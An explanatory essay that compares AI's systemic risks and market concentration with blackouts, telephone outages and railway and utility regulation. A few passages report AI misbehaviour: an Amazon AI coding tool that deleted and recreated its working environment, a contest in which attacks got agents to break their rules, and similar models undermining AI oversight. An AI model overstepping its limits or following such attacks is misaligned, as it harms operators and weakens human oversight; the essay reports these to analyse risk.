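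The voluntary system lasted almost four decades, partly because big cascades were rare. Most utilities were also regional monopolies that could charge customers for spare capacity, and each expected to need its neighbours' help one day. *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why*, the engineering magazine ENR's report on the 2003 blackout, judged that the system had worked reasonably well for 37 years. But the utilities funded the council and voted on its rules, some of which were vague, and a company that failed an audit did not have to correct anything.

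Competition weakened the arrangement in the 1990s. Neighbouring companies became rivals and had less reason to spend money on reliability that brought in no revenue. A federal task force recommended binding rules in 1998, but Congress put the proposal into larger energy bills that stalled over other issues.

### The blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines in northern Ohio sagged into trees that the company had not trimmed. Its alarm software had failed soon after 2 p.m., but its dispatchers did not realise this until 3:42, after three major lines had failed. The regional coordinator, MISO, was using some out-of-date data and had no signed agreement giving it authority over FirstEnergy.

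Shortly before 4:06 a relay disconnected another major line, which had no fault. The line was carrying so much current at such a low voltage that the relay's measurements matched those of a distant short circuit. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the relay "operated as it was designed to do". In the next seven minutes more than 508 generating units shut down, many of them to avoid damage, and an estimated 50 million people lost power. American losses were between $4 billion and $10 billion. An hour before the cascade, the network could have kept operating after any one of more than 800 possible failures.

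FirstEnergy could have prevented this blackout by trimming its trees, so the trigger was local. But trees had also helped start a blackout in the western states in 1996, and investigators had already recommended more careful trimming. Better tree trimming in Ohio would not have stopped a failure that began elsewhere from spreading.

The Task Force found that operators might have confined the blackout to northern Ohio by cutting off enough customers in time, a measure known as load shedding. In simulations, this required cutting about 1,500 MW, or 2.4 per cent of the 61,800 MW eventually lost. Operators may fear being sued for deliberately cutting off a city, so the Task Force recommended legal protection for those who follow approved guidelines.

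NERC identified seven violations of its rules but could not fine anyone. The Task Force's first recommendation was therefore to make the rules compulsory, and Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. NERC still drafts the standards, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must now approve them. ElectricNet's *Mandatory Reliability Standards Enforceable For First Time Starting June 18* (2007) reports that 83 standards became enforceable on June 18, 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

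North America has not had a blackout as large as those of 1965 and 2003 since 2003, but this is weak evidence that the grid has become safer. Two such blackouts in 38 years suggest a rate of about one every 20 years. At that rate, a 19-year gap would occur by chance about four times in ten.

The standards also left gaps. In February 2021 extreme cold froze gas equipment and power stations in Texas, and operators cut about 20,000 MW of demand to keep the grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died. An inquiry into a similar freeze in 2011 had recommended better protection against cold, but no federal rule required it.

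### Spain and Portugal in 2025

The grid of Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025 because its voltage rose too high. Alternating-current networks carry "reactive power", which supports the voltage. Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing some of it, but under Spanish rules most solar and wind plants absorbed it in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When their output fell shortly after 12:32 p.m., they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Generators then disconnected to protect their equipment, which pushed the voltage up further and caused more disconnections.

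Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because engineers had built it mainly to handle shortages of generation.

The voltage rules left almost no margin. Spain let its main network reach 435 kilovolts at times, while much of Europe kept to 420. Yet some generators only had to stay connected up to 435, so the rules could allow them to disconnect while the network was still within its limit. Some plants also broke the rules by disconnecting too early. Small rooftop solar systems disconnected as well, and grid operators could not monitor or control most of them. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, concluded that many factors combined to cause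 the blackout. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects some commentators' claim that too much renewable energy was the cause.

European law required the inquiry to be a joint one. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel's 49 members came from grid operators and regulators in many countries, and its two leaders worked for Austrian and Hungarian operators that the blackout had not affected. The panel published the facts in October 2025 and the causes the following March. It did not assign legal responsibility, which should have made companies readier to cooperate, but Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel had serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish companies. The panel's recommendations are voluntary, as NERC's rules were before 2007.

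### One fault in 114 telephone switches

The American telephone network failed in 1990 because the computers that route calls, known as switches, all had the same software fault. On the afternoon of 15 January, one of AT&T's switches in New York developed a minor equipment problem and stopped accepting new calls for four to six seconds while it reset. When it began sending calls again, the neighbouring switches updated their records. According to BTW Media, a flaw in a neighbour's software could damage its data if two call messages arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during this update. The neighbour then reset too, and its return triggered the same fault in other switches.

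According to Neumann's *Cause of AT&T network failure* (1990), AT&T had loaded this software into all 114 switches in mid-December. Each switch had a duplicate processor, but it ran the same software and failed in the same way. ThinkReliability, a consultancy, says that somebody accidentally added the faulty line after testing, and that the collapse blocked more than 50 million calls. The collapse lasted nine hours. *All Circuits are Busy Now* partly attributes it to AT&T's practice of letting switches shut down and reset over minor problems, which protected each switch but helped spread the fault.

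During AT&T's 1990 breakdown, other long-distance companies had working lines with spare capacity, but AT&T had a commercial reason to keep its customers from using them. Its chairman admitted that its operators had at first refused to give callers the numbers for reaching competitors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990).

More failures followed in 1991. In June, faulty software from a single supplier disrupted local networks on both coasts. In September, an AT&T centre in Manhattan switched to its own generators to relieve the electricity grid. Its power equipment failed, and nobody noticed the alarms until the batteries ran down. The failure blocked about five million calls and halted flights at New York's airports. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then proposed that telephone companies notify it and one another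 of failures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*. From 1992 the FCC required them to report any outage that affected at least 50,000 customers for 30 minutes, and it later lowered the threshold to 30,000.

The reports gave everyone a view of the network that no single company had. Richard Kuhn, a computer scientist at NIST, analysed the first two years of them. Software caused only 14 per cent of outages and 2 per cent of the total time that customers were without service, less than one might have expected after 1990. Overloads caused just 6 per cent of outages but 44 per cent of the lost time. Engineers who had studied only the famous failures would have concentrated on software rather than overloads.

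### Models that make the same mistakes

Like AT&T's switches, products built on the same AI model share its faults. Using models from different developers only partly protects against this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice test, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had four options, so models choosing at random among the wrong answers would have agreed only a third of the time. The most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. Misleading questions or mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this, because they would cause accurate models to be marked wrong together.

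Correlated errors matter most when one model checks another. Suppose a hospital uses two models to look for prescription errors and each misses 10 per cent of them. If their misses are independent, 1 per cent of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 10 per cent do, and the second model adds nothing. Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved, and that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

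AI agents also share vulnerabilities to attack. In a public contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded, and attacks that worked on one agent often worked on others.

### Shared suppliers

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that three developers accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models in 2025. AI services also share infrastructure. On 20 October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon's cloud business interfered with each other and erased the address of a database that many other services needed. Thousands of companies, including the AI search company Perplexity, had trouble for much of the day.

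Cloudflare's outage a month later was more like AT&T's. Cloudflare protects websites and speeds up their traffic, and it uses a machine-learning model to detect bots. On 18 November a change to a database doubled the size of a file the model needed. Cloudflare's system automatically sent the file to machines across its network, where it exceeded a limit and crashed their software. The websites of ChatGPT and Claude both became hard to reach, although neither model had failed, so anyone who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost access to both.

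AI may also add to the risk in the infrastructure it runs on. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that one of Amazon's AI coding tools had interrupted a cloud service for 13 hours by deleting and recreating the environment it was working on. Amazon said the interruption was very limited and blamed an employee's access settings.

It is less clear whether one AI service's failure can overload the next, as in the three-line example. Claude and Perplexity both had trouble during a ChatGPT outage in June 2024, and TechCrunch speculated that people switching from ChatGPT had overloaded them. The evidence for this is little more than the timing.

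### Agents that pass on errors

Errors can also spread between AI agents that work together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that teams of agents working without checks on one another amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, while teams coordinated by a central agent amplified them 4.4 times. These were small teams on set tasks, so the numbers do not apply directly to agents on the open internet, but they suggest that a checkpoint can contain errors, somewhat as a circuit breaker contains a fault.

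Agents have also had problems in less controlled settings. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts and control of computers, and saw some unsafe practices pass from one agent to another. In early 2026 the security company Wiz found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had left open a database containing access keys for about 1.5 million agent accounts. An attacker could have taken over any of them. Nobody has yet documented a large cascade among agents, but it is unclear who would have detected a slow one.

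### Who sees the whole system

Electricity and telephone regulators arrived at much the same set of safeguards. AI has parts of most of them.

| Safeguard | Electricity and telephones | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the whole system | Regional grid coordinators; outage reports to the FCC | Each company monitors its own service |
| Duties to the rest of the network | Binding grid standards since 2007 | Mostly voluntary sharing of information |
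| Reserve | Grid must survive the loss of any one part | No general rule |
| Authority to disconnect | Relays and grid operators | Developers and cloud companies, for the models they host |
| Joint inquiry | Expert panels with members from several companies | Mostly companies' own reports |

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, is perhaps the closest equivalent to the council of 1968. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. They have good reason to do so, since an attack on one developer's model may also work on another's. But the forum cannot penalise a member that withholds information.

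Financial regulators have gone further. On 18 November 2025, the day of Cloudflare's outage, European authorities named 19 technology suppliers as critical to finance, which they will supervise directly. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Cloudflare, OpenAI or Anthropic. Bank supervisors can therefore learn something about how far banks depend on the same cloud suppliers, but less about how far they depend on a particular model. Nobody has comparable information across hospitals, courts and schools.

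A developer can switch off a faulty model that it hosts, by choice or on a government's orders, but not one whose weights are public. Even with a hosted model, a sudden shutdown could cause the kind of failure it was meant to prevent, much as generators caused a regional blackout by disconnecting to avoid damage. The AI equivalent of load shedding would be to switch off the riskiest functions first. For instance, a developer might stop agents from making payments while still letting doctors look up drug interactions.

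### No known limit and no control room

Unlike AI regulators, grid operators can calculate how much current a line will carry and judge the state of the whole network from a few measurements. If an American grid's frequency falls well below 60 cycles a second, for example, they know that demand is exceeding supply. Nobody knows how many hospitals can safely rely on one AI model, and no instrument would show that they were near the limit. Grid operators can also respond from control rooms, whereas AI use is spread across millions of products and private conversations.

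Shared errors can also do harm without interrupting service. Elliot Kim and colleagues tested models on job applications as well as exam questions. If many employers' models make the same mistake about an applicant, all of those employers may reject that person. An outage report would not record this harm, because every system would appear to be running normally.

### Whether to build an equivalent

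A single control room for AI seems a bad idea at present. Its operators could see little without monitoring what people ask their models, and whoever ran it would gain a dangerous amount of power. It would also be a tempting target for attackers. The operators would have no equivalent of the 100 MW limit to enforce, so they might shut down useful services on weak evidence. Unlike households on a power grid, AI users can often switch to another model within minutes. So far the worst AI outages have lasted hours and mostly caused inconvenience.

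The harm from an AI outage grows as people hand over more work and forget how to do it themselves. No single company has enough reason to pay for reserves that mainly protect others, and the electricity industry took 39 years to move from a voluntary council to binding rules. Outage reporting is a better place to start, because the FCC learned where the telephone network was weak simply by requiring companies to report outages above a set threshold. Developers and cloud companies could report large outages, and any serious fault found in several models, to one public body. That body could convene a joint inquiry with leaders from unaffected companies and a legal right to the data, a right that would have helped the panel investigating the Iberian blackout.

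Essential services could also follow an N-1 rule and show that they can keep working without their main model. During an outage, a second developer's model would often be enough, provided it did not depend on the same cloud. But both models might make the same mistake, so services would also need a backup that fails differently, such as a simple rule-based check or a trained person. The Iberian panel recommended testing every three years whether power stations can restart without outside electricity. A hospital could test its own backup by switching off its main model for a day to see whether staff can still do the work.

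## Limiting the power of the firms that own the system

A hospital that can switch to another company's model has some protection against high prices as well as outages. Most customers of the early railways, power companies and telephone networks had no second supplier, so the owner could overcharge them or favour one customer over another even when the service was reliable.

### Why networks concentrate

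Suppose a telephone network costs $100 million a year to maintain, plus $10 for each customer. With a million customers, it costs $110 per customer. If two companies each build a network and split the customers equally, each spends $210 per customer. A company that gets ahead can therefore charge less, attract more customers and lower its cost per customer further. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could.

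A telephone network also becomes more valuable as people join. Ten subscribers form 45 possible pairs of callers, and twenty form 190, but two separate networks of ten form only 90 in total. A new subscriber will therefore usually prefer the larger network, even if it charges more. This effect is weaker for railways and power grids, but their fixed costs are very high.

American railways in the 1880s competed for traffic between large cities but often had no competitors in smaller towns. According to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, the railways gave rebates to large shippers, which hurt farmers, who sent too little freight to bargain. The favourable rates Standard Oil received helped it dominate the oil business. A railway that gave up rebates on its own would have lost its largest customers to a competitor, so the problem was structural by the one-agent test.

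### Publishing and fixing railway rates

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 applied the old duties of a common carrier to railways that crossed state lines. Every charge had to be "reasonable and just". A railway had to publish its rates, file them with the new Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), charge everyone exactly those rates, and give ten days' notice of any increase. The act banned rebates, as well as pools in which competing railways divided their traffic or earnings.

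Another clause stopped a railway from charging more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same line in similar circumstances. Suppose a railway charged $10 to carry a load between two cities, where it had competitors, and $15 to carry the same load from a town along the way, where it had none. It could comply by lowering the town's rate, raising the cities' rate, or doing both. In *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987) calculated that the railway would normally do both, unless the railways between the cities competed fiercely on price. Short-haul rates did fall after 1887, and long-haul rates rose.

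The ICC could not enforce its own orders. If a railway ignored one, the commission had to go to court, where the railway could introduce new evidence. *The Trans-Missouri Case* (Landry and Stone, 2003) explains that railways therefore tended not to answer charges fully until they reached a judge. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the power to reject an unreasonable rate did not include the power to set a reasonable one. In another case that year, it left the short-haul rule largely ineffective. The ICC won only one appeal to the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906, according to the encyclopedia entry *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*. In *125 Years Since the Interstate Commerce Act* (Kearney, Speta and colleagues), the legal historian James Ely blames Congress more than the judges, because it waited nearly two decades to strengthen the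 commission.

The duty to publish rates worked better than the ban on unfair ones. Thomas Merrill, a law professor who also contributed to that collection, explains that to prove discrimination, a shipper had to argue about how to divide the cost of a track among everything that travelled on it. Anyone could check whether a railway had charged its published rate, and secret rebates eventually stopped. But railways learned to write tariffs that suited one favoured customer, and nearly all filings went unread. Merrill thinks the filings gave the public an "illusion of comprehensive regulation".

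The Hepburn Act of 1906 finally allowed the ICC to set maximum rates, but only after it had condemned the existing ones at a hearing. *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)* did not specify how high a reasonable rate should be, so the courts applied an earlier ruling that a company was entitled to a fair return on its property. The act also limited railways' freedom to carry goods they owned. A railway with its own coal mines could charge every mine a high rate and hurt only its competitors, because its own mines' payments stayed within the company.

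Once the ICC had real power, it could also keep rates too low. It refused the general rate increases that railways requested in 1910, although their costs were rising. The historian Albro Martin argued that such decisions left the industry short of capital before the First World War. In 1920 Congress told the commission to set rates that would give the railways as a whole a fair return.

### The regulated franchise

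Electricity companies originally needed a city's permission, called a franchise, to run wires through its streets. Cities often granted several franchises, and bribery was common. States began to take over regulation in 1907, and by about 1920 almost all of them had done so. A state commission typically protected one company from competition in its territory. In return, the company had to serve everyone there at prices the commission approved.

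Commissions set those prices by a method called rate-of-return regulation:

Required revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is what the company has invested in plant that serves the public, minus the depreciation that customers have already paid for. The figures below are for an imaginary company.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Original cost of plant | $1,000 million |
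| Depreciation to date | $400 million |
| Rate base | $600 million |
| Allowed return, at 8 per cent | $48 million |
| Operating costs and taxes | $112 million |
| This year's depreciation | $40 million |
| Required revenue | $200 million |

If the company sells 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, it can charge an average of 10 cents for each. The commission may exclude the cost of a plant that the company should not have built, and shareholders then pay for it.

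The method makes it easier to raise money for expensive plant, but it also favours expensive plant over cheaper solutions. Suppose the company needs more capacity on summer afternoons. It could build a $100 million substation that lasts 40 years, which would cost customers $10.5 million in the first year ($8 million in return and $2.5 million in depreciation). Or it could pay factories $5 million a year to use less power at busy times. This is cheaper, but the company earns no return on the $5 million because it is an operating cost. If the company can raise capital at 6 per cent and the commission allows a return of 8 per cent, the substation gives shareholders $2 million above the cost of capital in the first year. Knowledge Problem's *Is Our 20th-Century Grid Up to the Current Task?* argues that this bias did less harm when the country needed a standard network built quickly, and does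 more now that software and flexible demand can often replace new plant.

Some companies wanted to be regulated. Samuel Insull, who built up Chicago's Commonwealth Edison, lobbied for state commissions, partly because investors would lend more readily to a company with a secure territory. Hausman and Neufeld (2002), in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, studied company bonds from 1910 to 1919 and found that state regulation reduced borrowing costs only slightly.

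Economists still disagree about whether customers gained from state regulation of electric utilities. Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* summarises the evidence. Gregg Jarrell found that the states that adopted regulation first had lower prices than the others, and that their prices then fell more slowly. This suggests that the companies used regulators to protect themselves from competition. A counterargument is that higher prices may have been necessary to pay for investment, because a corrupt city council could demand lower prices or bribes once a company had paid for its wires. Christopher Knittel found that states with capacity shortages and few electrified homes adopted regulation earlier, which fits this explanation.

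Thomas Lyon and Nathan Wilson tested the reply. If regulation protected investment, companies should have invested more under it, but between 1902 and 1937 they invested more slowly under it. The data are limited, and commissions could also have slowed investment by keeping prices too low. Jarrell's finding about prices makes low prices a less likely explanation, so the evidence suggests that the companies gained more than their customers.

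### Taking holding companies apart

A state commission could examine a local electricity company's accounts but had little power over an owner in another state. By the 1920s, most local companies belonged to holding companies, which exist to own shares in other firms. *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies*, a review by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 1995), reports that sixteen holding-company systems generated 76.4 per cent of the electricity from privately owned plants between 1929 and 1932, and that three of them generated 44.5 per cent.

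A small investment could control a very large system. Suppose an operating company has $1,000 million in assets and raises 80 per cent of its money from bonds and non-voting shares. The other $200 million comes from voting shares, and owning about half of them, worth $100 million, is enough for control. A holding company buys that half and raises the $100 million in the same proportions, so $10 million is enough to control it. A second holding company buys that $10 million stake and raises its money the same way, so an investor with $1 million can control both holding companies and $1,000 million of power stations and wires. In 1931, five real systems were controlled through common stock worth less than 1 per cent of their assets.

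The owners used this control to take money from customers. Holding companies sold engineering and management services to their own subsidiaries, sometimes at a profit of more than 300 per cent. The subsidiaries then counted the bills as operating costs and passed them on to households through the formula above. Investors suffered too, because the companies owed fixed interest whatever they earned. Fifty-three holding companies went bankrupt between 1929 and 1936.

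The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 changed the industry's structure instead of its prices. Holding companies that operated across several states had to register with the SEC, which limited each one, with some exceptions, to a single connected system in one region. They could keep other businesses only if those were related to the utility business. They could not borrow from their own utilities and had to provide services to them at cost. State commissions were then regulating companies small and simple enough to understand.

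The restructuring took time but largely worked. The Supreme Court upheld the act's main provision in 1946, and the SEC had nearly finished the work by 1952. By the early 1980s, the SEC was recommending repeal because investors had other protections and the act discouraged companies from trying new arrangements. Congress repealed it in 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* explains that federal and state regulators kept access to holding companies' books.

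### Opening the telephone network

Telephone regulators tried to preserve the benefits of a large network while letting other companies use it. By 1907, independent companies had almost half of America's telephones, but AT&T owned the main long-distance network and refused to connect with most of those companies. In many towns, a shop needed two telephones to reach all its customers.

In December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice-president, wrote to the attorney general to avoid an antitrust suit. AT&T promised to sell its shares in Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies without approval, and connect independent companies to its long-distance lines. The Kingsbury Commitment did not require AT&T to connect local calls between rival exchanges in the same town, so subscribers still had the main reason to join the larger local network. In 1921 Congress let the Interstate Commerce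 Commission exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law. The commission approved 271 of the 274 purchases that AT&T proposed over the next thirteen years, and by the early 1930s the company had about four-fifths of the country's telephones.

AT&T also prohibited customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its lines. Thomas Carter, a Texan inventor, sold a device called the Carterfone, which held a telephone handset against a two-way radio so someone on a ranch or an oil field could join a call. AT&T said such attachments could damage the network. In 1968 the FCC ruled that the company could not ban devices that did no harm. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective box to connect them. The FCC replaced the boxes in the late 1970s with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet, and answering machines, fax machines and modems became ordinary consumer goods.

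Competition in long-distance calls was harder to arrange because every competitor still needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974. Under the settlement, AT&T kept its long-distance and manufacturing businesses but gave up its local companies, which became seven regional firms on 1 January 1984. The regional firms had to give every long-distance company equal access to their lines. They had no reason to favour one company over another, since they could not sell most long-distance calls themselves.

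AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to about half by the mid-1990s, and call prices fell a great deal. Some of the price drop came from an accounting change in which the FCC moved part of the cost of local lines from call charges to monthly bills. But customers must have gained something by leaving AT&T, or it would hardly have lost so much of the market.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to bring competition to local calls too. Established local companies had to connect with new ones and lease them parts of their networks. In return, the regional firms could enter long distance once they had opened their own markets. Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman, writes in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) that the commission took more than 100 actions to carry out the act. By the end of 2004, new companies served just under a fifth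 of local lines, many of them using equipment leased from the established companies. The courts then rejected some of the leasing rules, and the FCC dropped most of the rest. In 2005 one of the regional firms bought AT&T and took its name.

Wheeler concludes that "scale won". Still, AT&T did not recover its old position, because people could now use mobile phones and cable networks. A rule that makes a firm share its network depends on regulators' willingness to keep enforcing it, whereas a second network gives customers an alternative even if regulators lose interest.

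### Whether regulators protect incumbents

Critics describe the ICC's approval of AT&T's purchases as one of many cases of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. In the 1890s Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, expected the ICC to end up shielding the railways from an angry public.

Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC*, described how this happened. An agency needs political support to keep its budget and powers. Farmers and shippers supported the ICC at first, but they lost interest once it had dealt with the worst discrimination. After the First World War, the commission turned increasingly to the railways for support, and by the 1930s they were praising it warmly. Relying on them weakened the ICC when lorries and aircraft took their traffic, because the commission still saw transport from the railways' point of view.

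In later years the ICC sometimes prevented railways from competing. In 1961 the Southern Railway introduced a grain wagon that held 100 tons, about four times the usual load, and proposed to cut its rates by about 60 per cent. The ICC blocked the cut because it would hurt competitors, and the railway won only after four years of litigation.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that businesses seek regulation because government can do things for them that they cannot do alone, such as keep out new competitors. A few firms gain a great deal from such a rule, while each customer loses too little to organise against it. Stigler's evidence included weight limits for lorries, which were stricter in states where railways carried freight over shorter distances and so competed more directly with lorries.

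In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese think Stigler's article improved the study of regulation but overstated the power of business. The lorry limits have another possible explanation, because railways carry freight further in sparsely populated states, where heavy lorries endanger fewer people. Businesses also fail to stop many rules they oppose. The theory had not predicted that, within a few years of the article, the United States would remove much of the regulation that had protected airlines, trucking companies and telephone companies from competition.

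The effects of the 1887 act also fell between the two extremes. Gilligan and colleagues found that the share prices of some short-haul shippers and some railways rose in response to the act, so both groups apparently gained. Shippers between the large cities, who paid the higher long-haul rates, probably did not gain.

The risk of capture seems to depend partly on what an agency controls. The ICC and the state commissions could keep competitors out, the power an established company most wants to influence. By contrast, the Carterfone ruling and the equal-access rules required an established company to let others in. AT&T could delay such rules or make them expensive to use, as it did with its protective boxes, but it had little to gain from them.

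### Who owns the AI industry

Wheeler describes AI as a stack of layers, each depending on the one below. Companies at any layer can become a bottleneck for those above.

| Layer | Largest owners | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia designs most AI chips; TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones | Google's and Amazon's own designs; Huawei in China |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Oracle, specialist firms such as CoreWeave, or building one's own |
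| Models | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Smaller laboratories and open-weight models |
| Applications | Microsoft, Google and Apple, through software people already use | Thousands of independent products |

Synergy Research, a market analyst, estimated that the three largest cloud companies together held a little over 60 per cent of the world market in 2025. Google appears in every row of the table because it designs chips, runs a cloud business, develops models and owns Gmail and Android.

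The lower layers cost too much for most newcomers to enter. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent around $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres, and planned to spend far more in 2026. In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. These commitments could increase concentration even if they prove to be mistakes, because the richest companies could survive a fall in demand and buy the others' data centres cheaply.

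Some suppliers also own stakes in their customers. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI. Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic. They also rent computing power to it and sell models that compete with its own. Nvidia has invested in several companies that buy its chips. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned in January 2025 that such partnerships could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers and could give the cloud company sensitive information about the developer. These arrangements are much simpler than the holding-company pyramids of the 1920s, and nobody has shown similar abuse. But they could likewise make a supplier's sales look healthier than they are, since some of its revenue may come from money it invested in the customer.

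### Wheeler's case for open access

Wheeler thinks regulators should focus on how the owners of essential facilities behave, because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules about it to keep up. He expects competition to reduce the profits from selling models, as it did with long-distance calls, so developers will try to make their money from applications. They could then favour their own products by refusing competitors access, bundling services together or making their own application the default.

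In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, which made a coding application, with only a few days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting customers. The sale to OpenAI fell through, and Windsurf got its access back after a different company bought it. Most businesses may refuse to supply a competitor, and Windsurf could offer other developers' models, but a railway in 1890 could not legally have treated a shipper this way.

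Wheeler proposes two steps under an expert agency. First, companies would have to offer computing power, models and distribution on fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms, with exceptions for safety and national security. The agency would then handle safety audits, consumer protection and civil rights. Wheeler argues that the second step is impossible without the first because nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test.

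That argument confuses access for inspection with access for commercial use. Britain's railway inspectors could enter any line, but its owner did not have to let competitors run trains on it. The American act of 1887 gave the ICC the right to see a railway's books but stated that a railway need not share its tracks. A government could likewise give auditors access to a model and still let the owner choose its customers.

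The safety exception would also cause disputes. A developer may have good reasons to deny a stranger access to a model that can break into computer networks. But it could also call a competitor's product unsafe just to exclude it, as AT&T did with the Carterfone. The FCC eventually addressed this problem by publishing a technical standard, so manufacturers knew in advance what they had to do. Regulators could require AI developers to publish their conditions for access to dangerous capabilities and apply the same conditions to their own applications, though it is harder to specify a trustworthy customer than a safe telephone plug.

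Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) adds that early access can have unplanned benefits. Researchers in the late 1960s built the beginnings of the internet on ordinary telephone lines, which AT&T had to make available without discrimination. A 1956 settlement had also opened the company's patents to others. According to the article, the internet's early openness depended on such decisions, so its success is poor evidence for leaving AI alone.

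### Utilities without a national regulator

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson goes further than Wheeler and calls AI companies utilities. In *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, she argues that size is a problem even when a company behaves well, because a democracy has to be able to regulate the firms it is responsible for. Railways and telephone companies were mostly national, so national governments could control them. AI companies sell across borders, and Bryson thinks only treaties can match their reach.

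Under Bryson's proposal, governments that joined a treaty would receive a share of the companies' revenue in proportion to the data, customers and infrastructure they supplied. They could leave and rejoin easily, and no single country would have a veto. Decisions might need the support of governments representing 70 per cent of the population covered. In return, companies would get stable costs and laws, but members would penalise those that did not comply.

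The holding companies of the 1920s support the diagnosis, since they escaped control by operating in more states than any one commission could regulate. The remedy is less certain, because Congress could impose a law on all the states, but no comparable body exists above the United States and China. The telegraph treaty of 1865 succeeded because every member gained from connected lines, whereas sharing out revenue would probably leave the companies' home countries with less. Bryson acknowledges that the plan is ambitious. A group of large markets acting together might still have some influence, because few companies would want to lose access to the whole group.

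### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

The strongest reason not to treat AI developers as utilities is that they compete with one another. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, and that Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 per cent. The leading firm in a natural monopoly does not usually lose its position within two years.

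Prices have also fallen quickly without any regulator ordering it. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index reported that the cost of using a model about as capable as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of text) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Open-weight models add to the pressure on prices, since anyone with suitable computers can run them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the leading closed models on average, and they are still only months behind.

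The economics of models also differ from those of a telephone network. Training is a large fixed cost, but each answer also uses computing power, so serving another customer adds a significant cost. A person who uses Claude gains little directly from other people using it, though developers can learn from their customers' use. These conditions might leave room for only a few leading developers, but not necessarily just one.

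Utility rules could make the market for general-purpose AI less competitive. A state franchise works by keeping other suppliers out. Rate-of-return regulation would reward AI companies for building more data centres, which they already have strong reasons to do, and a commission would struggle to value chips that may be obsolete in a few years. A duty to publish every price and stick to it can also help firms collude. Railway cartels often failed because their members secretly undercut one another, and this duty makes that harder. If three AI developers had to follow the same rule, they might find it easier to keep prices high without meeting to agree on them.

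This case is weaker for chips and cloud computing, because a company that runs an open-weight model still needs chips and usually a cloud provider. The developers of open models may also stop publishing them, especially if they catch up and want to earn back their costs. Even in a competitive market, a business can be tied to one supplier once its data, software and staff habits depend on that supplier.

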